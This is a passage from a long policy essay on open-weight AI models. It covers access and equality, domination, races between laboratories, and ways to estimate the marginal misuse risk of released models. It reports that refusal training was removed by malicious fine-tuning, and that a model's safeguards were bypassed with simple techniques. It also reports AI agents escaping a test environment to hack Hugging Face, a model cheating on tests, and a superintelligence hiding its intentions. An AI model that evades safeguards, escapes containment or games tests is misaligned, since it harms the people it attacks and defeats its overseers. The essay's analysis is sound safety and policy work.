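People who don't own chips can rent a small share of someone else's. Suppose each of a hundred pupils sends 10,000 tokens a day, or roughly 7,500 words, to K3 and receives as many back. At the usual price of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, the school would pay $18 a day, or 18 cents per pupil. Many schools could afford this. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite World Bank figures showing that one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day, and 18 cents is 6% of a $3 daily budget. Two billion people have no internet connection, so they can't use a hosted model.

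Smaller models reduce the cost further, and some run offline once downloaded. The models that activists run on laptops for privacy would also work for a rural school with a laptop and reliable electricity.

Figures on actual use are less encouraging. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the cost of deploying open models at about a sixth of that of closed ones, yet cites research in which closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Open models with a fifth of the use at a sixth of the price would earn about 4% of the revenue, so the 95% follows almost entirely from their low price. The 80% matters more, because it suggests that low cost alone was not enough to attract most users. Closed models may have been better, easier to use, or free to the user through a chat page.

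Open models may also help people who never use them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the split between open and closed models in one marketplace changes with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that they compete. If so, a closed developer has to charge less than it otherwise would, and its poorer customers benefit. The figures on use would not reflect this effect. They also predate K3, so they may understate what open models contribute now.

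Open weights have their clearest advantage in language. A company that sells a closed model has little commercial reason to perfect it for a language with few paying customers, but speakers of that language can fine-tune an open model themselves. The Chatham House essay, from 2024, gives the examples of Polyglot-Ko, then the best model for Korean, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that uses open-source tools to preserve its language. However, *LLM Harms* cites an estimate that 45% of the world's people still lacked a language model in their mother tongue, years after capable open weights became available. Besides access to the weights, speakers need recordings, texts, engineers and money.

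### Other ways to share the benefits

A government can buy people access to AI. In May 2026 Malta agreed with OpenAI that every citizen who completes a short course will get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, according to the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Access to Artificial Intelligence as an Economic Advantage*. This helps someone with a cheap phone and no technical skill more quickly than a 1.56-terabyte model download would. The legal scholar Frazier, in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, compares AI with electricity, for which rural Americans waited decades. The comparison favours subsidy over publication, because farmers needed power lines rather than generator designs, and the lines came largely through public loans.

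Subsidies and open weights work better together than either does alone. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that a government that guarantees access through a single provider may lock itself in and weaken competition. After the free year, Malta will have to accept OpenAI's price or move many people to a different product. A government that subsidised an open-weight model could change hosts while everyone kept using the same model.

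Governments can also build models. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers used a French public supercomputer to produce BLOOM, a fully open model that covers 46 languages. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose weights, training data and code are all open. A public builder can put neglected languages first and need not earn a profit, and public money solves the health services' free-rider problem. But the largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, one fortieth as many as K3. A model of that size can still be good enough for a school, but a government that wants to match the leading companies will have to keep spending heavily. It could get more for its money by paying for chips and running a model someone else has published. Participants in the workshop that Smith and colleagues describe proposed both shared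 public computing and "public option" AI.

The last alternative is to share the profits from AI instead of the models. A state could tax those profits and spend the money on its poorest citizens. Seger and her co-authors also discuss a windfall clause, a developer's promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Cash lets people decide what they need most, and a family may need a doctor more than a chatbot. But Kenya cannot easily tax a company in California or Beijing, and a windfall clause pays out only if the developer makes extraordinarily large profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions that providing a useful technology can avoid.

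### What equality requires

Equality requires that the worst-off can use AI good enough for the tasks their income and opportunities depend on. It requires open weights only where no other feasible policy would serve them as well. That is probably the case for speakers of languages that no company finds profitable to serve, and for countries too poor to bargain with a foreign developer or train their own model. It is much less clear for the largest models, because a state that can pay for hosted access could meet the same need with a closed model. The state would then depend on a single company, which is a separate concern about power.

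It is not settled how good people's access to AI must be for it to count as fair. *Agentic Inequality* points out that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. If fairness requires only a decent minimum, an open model three months behind the best closed one is easily good enough for a school. If it requires two pupils competing for a university place to have equal help, open release will not be enough, because the richer family can still buy more computing power and run the same model for longer.

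The worst-off may also bear more of the harm. A rural hospital with no cybersecurity staff could gain a great deal from a free model, but it would also be among the easiest targets for a criminal using the same model. The difference principle concerns how the worst-off fare overall, so it cannot justify a release until someone has estimated both the benefits and the harms to them.

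## Power: open models as a protection against domination

If Malta's agreement with OpenAI goes to plan, every citizen who finishes the course will have free access to a good model for a year. Even if OpenAI never turns any of them away, an accountant in Valletta who rebuilds her business around ChatGPT will depend on a company that could raise its price, change what the model will do or close her account. Many defenders of open models object to this dependence even when the service is excellent. They see freedom as something a person can lack even when nobody is interfering with her.

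### The doorkeeper

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent three decades developing such an account, which he calls freedom as non-domination. The idea goes back to ancient Rome, where a slave whose master let him do as he liked was still a slave. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit explains how this freedom differs from simply being left alone. He extends an image from Isaiah Berlin, who compared a free choice to a set of open doors. For Berlin, a person is less free if somebody has shut one of the doors, even one she had no wish to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper, because if a doorkeeper can shut any door at will, she gets through only because he lets her.

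Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives more exact conditions for domination. One agent dominates another in some choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. To interfere is to remove an option, penalize it, mislead the person about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The agent, which can be a person, a company or a state, must know that it has this power but need never use it. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. If the employer is tolerant, the worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission.

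A company that hosts a closed model can close a user's account, raise the price, or train the model to steer people's opinions without telling them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access. Hamilton accepts that blocking him may have been reasonable, but objects that a private company made a decision about an election and that the people affected had no way to hold it to account.

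Some of this power matters very little. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties. These are the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating with others and managing their own affairs. A company that can close someone's account with an image generator hardly threatens them. But Pettit also thinks the basic liberties vary with technology. If people come to need AI to earn a living or deal with public offices, a company that controls their access will have power over basic liberties too. Pettit considers people adequately protected if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A journalist who softens her criticism of an AI company because she depends on her account with it does not have that protection.

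### Yeomen and serfs

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that if AI becomes central to the future, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A yeoman farmed his own land, while a serf worked a lord's land and could not leave without permission. Alexander thinks that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property. He accepts that there are other ways to stay free, but considers them "fewer and harder".

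Brooks draws on the same history in the AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He warns that if developers keep their best models behind paywalls, small businesses and public agencies will have to automate their work with "digital plows" rented from a few firms. He calls a closed developer's assurances of privacy or access "parchment guarantees", which users who hold the weights do not have to rely on.

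Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. This is a familiar drawback of open release, but on this view it is also an advantage, because developers cannot threaten to take the weights away.

The comparison with land has limits, because a field stays useful for centuries, while a model may be out of date within a year. Alexander notes that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it as a leading laboratory could. They therefore depend on someone releasing newer models. Brooks concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to release them, and perhaps only for a time. When he wrote, Meta had already suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls.

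### What openness does to a race

The accountant depends on one company for one service, but a single developer might get so far ahead that everyone depended on it for nearly everything. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined how openness would change that danger. By openness he mainly meant promptly publishing source code and research ideas.

He reasons that if all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A single developer is then less likely to gain a large enough lead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone has AI, no small group can have "AI superpower".

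But a close race also makes it harder to be careful. Suppose the leading developer finishes a very capable system and needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. If it has a two-year lead, it can wait and still be ahead. If its lead is three months, about what the best closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro, a less careful rival could overtake it halfway through. The leader has a similar problem if making its system safe also makes it slower. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. An agreement to wait would solve both problems, but with more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will refuse.

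Coordination would matter after the race too. Bostrom calls a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the top a "singleton". It could be a dictatorship or an arrangement in which many people shape the future together. Openness makes either kind less likely, which could be disastrous if some future technology makes attack much cheaper than defence. For example, if many independent groups could cheaply engineer a microbe that wrecks the natural environment, and protection against it were unaffordable, one of them would probably release it eventually.

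Openness could help the governments and companies that are already powerful, depending on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, sharing models removes the advantage of having secret ideas, but owning chips remains an advantage. Because the wealthy can buy more chips and governments can control them to some extent, influence over AI would roughly follow existing wealth and power.

If ideas are scarce, openness may instead help small groups. A secretive team has to discover everything itself, which gives large teams a more than proportional advantage. When everyone publishes, any team might add the last missing idea to what the others have found, so its chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. If a company with 1,000 researchers competes against 100 groups of ten, and a team's chances under secrecy rise with the square of its size, the company wins 99% of the time. With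 openness, it wins half the time, and otherwise the winner is one of the small groups, which the public may know nothing about.

The hardware that Kimi K3 needs suggests that computing power is now a serious constraint. If so, openness shifts influence from the companies with the best ideas to those with the most chips, and these may well be the same companies.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that these political effects are negative on balance from the perspective of someone whose main aim is to avoid an existential catastrophe. He was much more favourable to openness about safety methods, goals and plans. He also noted that developers who intend to be open now and closed later get the early benefits at little risk, but nobody can treat their openness as a commitment to share advanced AI.

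His argument applies less strongly to weights than to ideas. Someone who downloads K3 can run it, but does not learn everything about how Moonshot trained it and probably could not afford to repeat the training. Publishing weights therefore tightens the race between laboratories less than publishing methods would, and also does less to stop one laboratory from pulling ahead.

### Buterin on spreading power and favouring defence

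Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, fears both an AI that escapes human control and a government powerful enough to prevent that. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use facial recognition on camera footage to identify the participants, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or weeks later. He suggested that people who would trust their own government with control of AI should imagine the government being chosen at random from the world's major powers.

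He also set out the case for central control. A single authority could switch off a dangerous system, and developers would have no reason to race. He calls the alternative "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has a powerful AI and none can take over. He thinks everything we know about politics makes this look healthier, but he doubts that it would be stable. Suppose one AI scores 12 on a scale of ability and another scores 10. If both scores double every year, the leader stays 20% ahead. If they are squared every year instead, the lead grows to 44% after one year and 107% after two.

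Buterin proposes speeding up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, an approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, his 2023 essay on the subject draws an analogy with Switzerland, whose mountains made its small communities hard to attack and so helped them keep power local. Better cybersecurity and privacy tools might likewise let many people hold powerful AI without needing a strong ruler to protect them from one another.

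He therefore accepts much of the case for openness. He prefers a security-focused open-source movement to closed companies, and he thinks closed software would be especially dangerous in devices that read people's brains. But he rejects the view that faster progress is always better, and he treats AI as a special case because it might replace humanity.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, also considered restrictions, two of which are listed by Coinlive, another cryptocurrency site. One is legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, so a company that published weights might still have to answer for the results. The other is a worldwide "soft pause" on hardware. Bitcoinist reports that this could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, and that nobody could practically exempt one device without exempting them all. This limits domination, because whoever controlled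 the pause would have to apply it to everyone, including themselves, and so could not use the threat of it to reward friends or punish critics. They would still have enormous power, and Buterin admits that persuading the world to accept such a system would be very hard.

### Three hard cases

On Pettit's view, a company with the only useful model dominates its users in anything important for which they need the model, even if it offers the model free to everyone and has never refused anybody. Someone who cares only about being left alone would have no complaint against such a company. Promising to stay generous would not end the domination, since the company could break the promise. Publishing the weights would end it if people were able to run them, but only until a better version made the old one useless.

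Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whom Pettit answers in a 2026 paper, thinks people have a stronger complaint against ranking below other people than against being in someone's power. A company is not a person, so its users cannot rank below it, although they might rank below the executives who run it. Pettit replies that, on Kolodny's view, a husband with legal power over his wife could solve her problem just by being kind and regretting the power, even though she would be no more secure than before. This reply is convincing, but it does not show that the company must publish its model. If publication would let criminals attack hospitals, the patients' basic liberties would count too.

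When a developer publishes a model that only large firms can run, as Moonshot did with K3, most users still need a host to run it for them. But they can choose among several hosts, so no single host can cut them off from the model. This protection comes from competition, so it weakens if the hosts agree on whom to refuse or if they all depend on one supplier. K3's licence creates such a dependence, because large hosts need Moonshot's agreement. A licence without that condition would protect users better but bring Moonshot less money.

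The hardest case is a published model that is very good at sorting through camera footage and private messages. Both dissidents and the secret police can download it, but the police probably gain more, because they already have the cameras, the messages and the chips, and previously lacked the staff to go through everything. Open release then makes citizens easier to control, and the police don't need to depend on an AI company. How much the release helps a government depends on what it could have obtained anyway. Russia was already using AI to identify protesters before Meta released Llama, but a poorer state with no AI industry might gain a great deal.

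Keeping the model closed would not reliably protect the dissidents either, because a company might give in to the police rather than refuse to serve them. Hamilton notes that Elon Musk complied with Turkish leaders' demands to censor some content on X before an important election.

### When spreading a capability checks power

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist the state is also strong enough to dominate any one of its members. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. Even if all three are kind, he still depends on their goodwill. Simpson thinks everyone who lives among other people is in the same position, so nobody can have the freedom Pettit describes.

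Pettit replies that a group that might form one day does not yet have power over anyone. Racist customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows the others would back him in ordering her out. If they don't know this, she is only at risk of domination.

This reply works for powers that people can use only together, such as the power to vote out a government, but not for a capability that one person can use alone. If a published model let any stranger break into the clinic's computers without getting caught, everyone who knew how to do it could interfere with the clinic at will, and so would dominate it in Pettit's sense even without attacking. The clinic would no longer depend on one powerful party that controls access to the model, but it would be dominated by thousands of individuals instead.

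Spreading a capability limits power when it mainly helps people manage without the powerful or find out what the powerful are doing. A small model that drafts and translates on a user's own laptop helps her manage without a company. Brooks points out that access to weights also helps auditors look for propaganda or hidden faults in a model. But when one person can use a capability anonymously against people who have no good defence, spreading it only increases the number of people able to do harm.

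A private writing tool protects a million people even if some of them misuse it, but a few people misusing a devastating weapon are enough to cause a disaster. If one holder in a million would use such a weapon, ten holders would pose almost no danger, while ten million would include about ten attackers.

Many capabilities do both. A model that finds security holes can help the clinic close them or help a criminal exploit them, so the outcome depends on who acts first. A large company can have engineers fixing holes on the day the model is released, while the clinic may have nobody to do it. Buterin's approach is most useful here, because free security tools and automatic repairs would let the clinic close its holes before a criminal exploits them. If these defences are not ready, the release may make large companies safer and leave small institutions open to attack.

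### Rules that bind the company

Open weights are only one remedy for domination. Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, named three: protect the weak, regulate the strong, and give the weak new resources. Publishing a model is an example of the third. Regulation could instead leave the model on the company's servers but take away the company's discretion over it.

A law might require the company to serve anyone who follows published terms, to give notice and reasons before closing an account, and to keep old versions running for a fixed period. An independent tribunal could hear appeals. The accountant in Valletta would then have a right to the service, and a court could enforce Brooks's parchment guarantee. This would help her more than the weights of K3, which she cannot run. The company could still block criminals if it justified each decision.

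Pettit himself relies mainly on law, such as consumer protection and customers' right to sue as a group. He compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them. But a law protects people only if a state can enforce it. Hamilton doubts that individual countries can hold multinational technology companies to account, and calls for larger bodies like the European Union, which already limits how its biggest platforms collect data and requires them to police content.

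The state that enforces the law may also dominate people. Pettit's safeguards against this are elections, independent courts, free media and the right to protest. Where these work, binding rules can give most users much of the independence that open weights are meant to provide. Such rules do little for the dissident, whose government may control the courts and could use the rules to make the company hand over her plans.

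## Harm: what open release adds, and how to act under uncertainty

The dissident has a strong reason to want a model she can run herself. Whether that justifies publishing one depends partly on how much harm it would let other people do. This is hard to measure because most of the crimes people might use it for are older than AI. Criminals hacked hospitals before language models existed, and some now get help from closed models. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, the harm that open release adds. A model adds almost no risk by explaining something already on Wikipedia, even if the explanation sounds alarming.

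### Six steps to an estimate

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk and works through two kinds of misuse in full.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat | Individuals, small groups or states look for holes to break in through | Individuals or online groups alter photographs of acquaintances and public figures |
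| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers have long used automatic search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already do this, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. List the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Social media companies and a charity take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added harm | No known case of success with an open model | Users fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and there are real victims |
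| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition | Defenders can run the same models on their own systems | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers, and use them | Old models stay in circulation even if new ones are safer |

They concluded that open models add little risk of people exploiting software flaws, but considerable risk of people making fake sexual images. Both crimes predate open models, but programmers can repair a software flaw, while the victim of a fake image has no equivalent remedy.

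The fourth step requires choosing what to compare open release with. Kapoor and his co-authors warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. If people can easily get round a hosted model's filters, publishing its weights adds less harm than it first appears. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six of the studies incomplete. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was already online. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot by itself show that open release makes things worse.

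They also admit that the framework is not a complete method for deciding on release. It offers no way to weigh added harm against the benefits of release, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a developer learns little about the model's risks by testing only how often the version it plans to publish refuses them. Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

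OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company wanted to answer about releasing its model. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", at which, in biology, it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Playing this attacker, the company trained one copy of the model to excel at biology and another to excel at hacking, and trained both to stop refusing requests.

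OpenAI answered no to both. It compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had placed below the High level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than an open DeepSeek model that could search the web. The hacking copy improved very little. In simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 completed any attack without hints. The hacking copy usually failed for mundane reasons, such as poor time management or stopping too soon.

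The comparison has errors in both directions. The researchers did not train the rival open models to be dangerous, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training data were limited and their software tools were basic, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. This second error could grow as tools improve, because the weights will still be available.

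One result also bears on Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI removed about half of several sets of biology texts from gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar model trained on all of them. Developers who want to remove an ability this way may have to remove much more data, then test whether the ability is gone.

### How long the closed models stay ahead

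If closed models are well ahead in hacking, defenders can use them to prepare before criminals get an equally strong open model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published an estimate of this lead in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

In one test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst could probably do the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. In the other, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude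 Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore put closed models' lead at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months over open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to a closed model from February. AISI treats its results on simulated networks as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks are also undefended, so a model that gets through one might be caught in a real company.

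Open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten attempts with Claude cost as much as about 700 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model was less able, but a weaker model may eventually succeed if an attacker can keep running it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their hacking copy of gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level puzzles. They point out that someone searching published code in private could make hundreds of tries, but that needing so many would probably deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on another person's live system.

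### GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match this jump. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came close to matching it.

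Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the new model at the end of September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The blogger Vonk (2026) set out the main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. It took full control of other programs in 4% of 100 tasks, against 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. In another trial, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of attention from an Anthropic researcher. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

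Mythos Preview had comparable abilities four months earlier, so GLM-5.3 mainly added access without effective safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against the protected Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Vonk usually recommends running models at home because nobody can take them away, but he acknowledges that this also helps attackers.

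Anthropic sells access to closed models and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. But other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI ranked it the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

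Irregular's results are also partly reassuring. GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks, and it still trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which gave Pogorelec (2026) the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that ignores instructions is less useful to criminals, but a hospital would also hesitate to use it on its own network.

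*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat warranted, because American and British government testers had found in July that Kimi K3 could not complete an exploit on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, completed exploits on an average of 20. According to CAISI, K3 still scored 32% on the benchmark and beat GLM-5.2, because the test also gives credit for the earlier stages of an exploit. Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 suggest that K3's failure to complete exploits was reassuring for only a month or two.

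The best reply to Anthropic is that developers of closed models can also cause harm, and those models' safeguards can hinder the victims' response. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, their questions triggered the security filters of closed models, so they relied on an open model instead.

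### Attackers and defenders

The offence-defence balance is the question of whether a new tool helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But a software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every customer. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

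After somebody finds a flaw, the software company still has to write a repair and users have to install it. If the company takes two months and a small clinic installs updates every six months, the clinic may stay exposed for eight months, which is longer than the whole lead AISI measured. A bank that installs updates within a day would be safe after two months. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better tools and use them. GLM-5.3 makes it doubtful that defenders will keep better tools, and there have always been clinics that didn't use them.

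The balance is probably worse in biology. A programmer can repair a software flaw in an afternoon and send the repair to a million computers, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and has to reach people one at a time. A smaller increase in ability could therefore matter more there.

Tests show what models can do but not how often criminals use them, and even a count of real attacks would not give the marginal risk. Suppose a security agency finds that attacks using AI have doubled since a strong open model came out. Some attackers used the open model, while others used closed models through stolen accounts and might have done so even if there were no open model. To estimate the marginal risk, the agency would need to know how many of the attackers who used the open model would otherwise have used stolen accounts, and how many would have given up.

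### Many small additions

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk can mislead, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by less than 0.5 percentage points. Five developers, one after another, each publish a model that raises it by 0.4 points. Every release passes, but together they raise the chance by two points, four times the limit for a single release.

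This can happen without developers planning it. Between mid-June and early November 2026, Chinese companies published GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A tester who compared each with the best open model of the previous month would have seen modest steps, but comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with the open models of a year earlier would have shown a large change. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem with their own method and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well, since a series of releases could make it high without any obvious jump.

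The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effect is imperceptible. For the same reason, "my model adds very little" is a weak defence for a developer, although models, unlike the torturers' buttons, also do a great deal of good. This defence is closely related to the claim that someone else will release such a model anyway.

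A fixed limit on absolute risk would solve this problem, but once one model above the limit is in circulation, banning a second that is no more capable prevents little harm and deprives users of a competing product. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of what one more release does, as long as the developer takes other releases as given. But a rule for all developers affects every release, so a government making one has to add up the effects of all of them.

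### Two precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for cases in which an action may cause grave harm but nobody can prove that it will. A weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment, states that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Applied to open models, this means Z.ai could not have skipped cheap safety tests because nobody had yet proved GLM-5.3 dangerous.

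A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause grave harm until whoever wants to take it has shown that it is safe. Under that rule, Z.ai could not have published GLM-5.3, because no test can rule out every harmful way strangers might alter and use a model over the coming years.

Few people dispute the weak version, but it leaves open what counts as cost-effective. The usual objection to the strong version is that restrictions can also cause grave harm, an argument the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If governments ban open models, a hospital without security staff may lose the only tool it could afford for finding its security flaws, a few companies may gain the kind of power over everyone else that Pettit calls domination, and the dissident may go to prison. Nobody can prove that these things won't happen, so the strong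 principle forbids both the ban and the release, and gives no guidance.

A defender of precaution can reply that a developer could release a withheld model later but could not recall a published one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if someone expects to learn more before making a final decision, it can be worth giving up some benefit now to keep both choices open.

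This reply favours delay over immediate release, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban, because keeping the option to release a model has no value to someone who will never use it. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If criminals shut down the hospital during the six months when it could have been using the model, releasing the model later won't bring back the patients who died. A company that has the market to itself for long enough may become very hard to dislodge. Judge Warren had a point when he called the risks in the hydrogen bomb case unequal, but deciding whether to release a model requires estimating how unequal the risks are in that case and how much anyone would learn by waiting.

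### What waiting is worth

Suppose that publishing a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for a year, after which a newer model replaces it. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes 2,000 units of harm. The developer can publish now, or spend six months testing and then publish only if the test finds nothing wrong. Waiting would forfeit half the year's benefit.

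| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 120 | 5% × 2,000 = 100 | 20 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 95% × 60 = 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of the dangerous cases | 97.5% × 60 = 58.5 | 2.5% × 2,000 = 50 | 8.5 |
| Wait for a test that catches nothing | 60 | 5% × 2,000 = 100 | −40 |

Waiting is worth more than publishing now only if the test catches more than about 62% of the dangerous cases. A perfect test makes waiting worth nearly three times as much as publishing now, while a test that catches half of the dangerous cases makes it worth less than half as much, even though that test halves the expected harm. A developer that promises to wait should therefore be able to explain what it expects to find out.

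Shorter delays are much easier to justify. A two-week wait loses only 5 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile if it catches a little over 5% of the dangerous cases. In August 2026, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights roughly two weeks after announcing the model, once it had completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It also said it would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. One observer told the journalists he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

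The delay may not have achieved much. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws in software, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it already knew that the model could help attackers. The open question was whether the safeguards would hold, and Anthropic's staff got round most of them with simple techniques. Two weeks of trying to break the safeguards could have revealed this, but that would have helped only if Z.ai had been willing to change the model or keep it closed.

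Waiting can also help when the test is poor, because other people can prepare in the meantime. Suppose the test catches half of the dangerous cases, and software companies use the six months to repair enough flaws to cut the harm from 2,000 to 1,000. The expected harm falls to 25, and the value of waiting rises to 33.5, which is better than publishing now. If defenders do nothing with the time, the value stays at 8.5. So the case for delaying a model with strong hacking skills depends on both what the developer learns and how quickly the clinic installs its updates.

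The result is very sensitive to the 5%, which I made up. No test of any real model gives such a figure.

If the chance of danger is 6%, publishing now is worth 0, and at 7% it is worth −20. Two careful people could look at the same evidence on GLM-5.3, estimate the chance of danger at 4% and 8%, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish now without either making a mistake.

### Acting after the first serious incident

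Scott Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten essay compared users to yeomen and serfs, is neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last. He would still let developers publish them for now, and he expects governments to step in after the first serious incident.

He thinks the public resents making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, but demands action as soon as a small one has occurred. People who worry about AI have limited influence, so he thinks they should use it to push for early action only where waiting for the first incident would be too late. A hostile superintelligence would justify early action, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't think hacking would, because although criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, he expects governments to ban the models long before the damage could bring down the internet.

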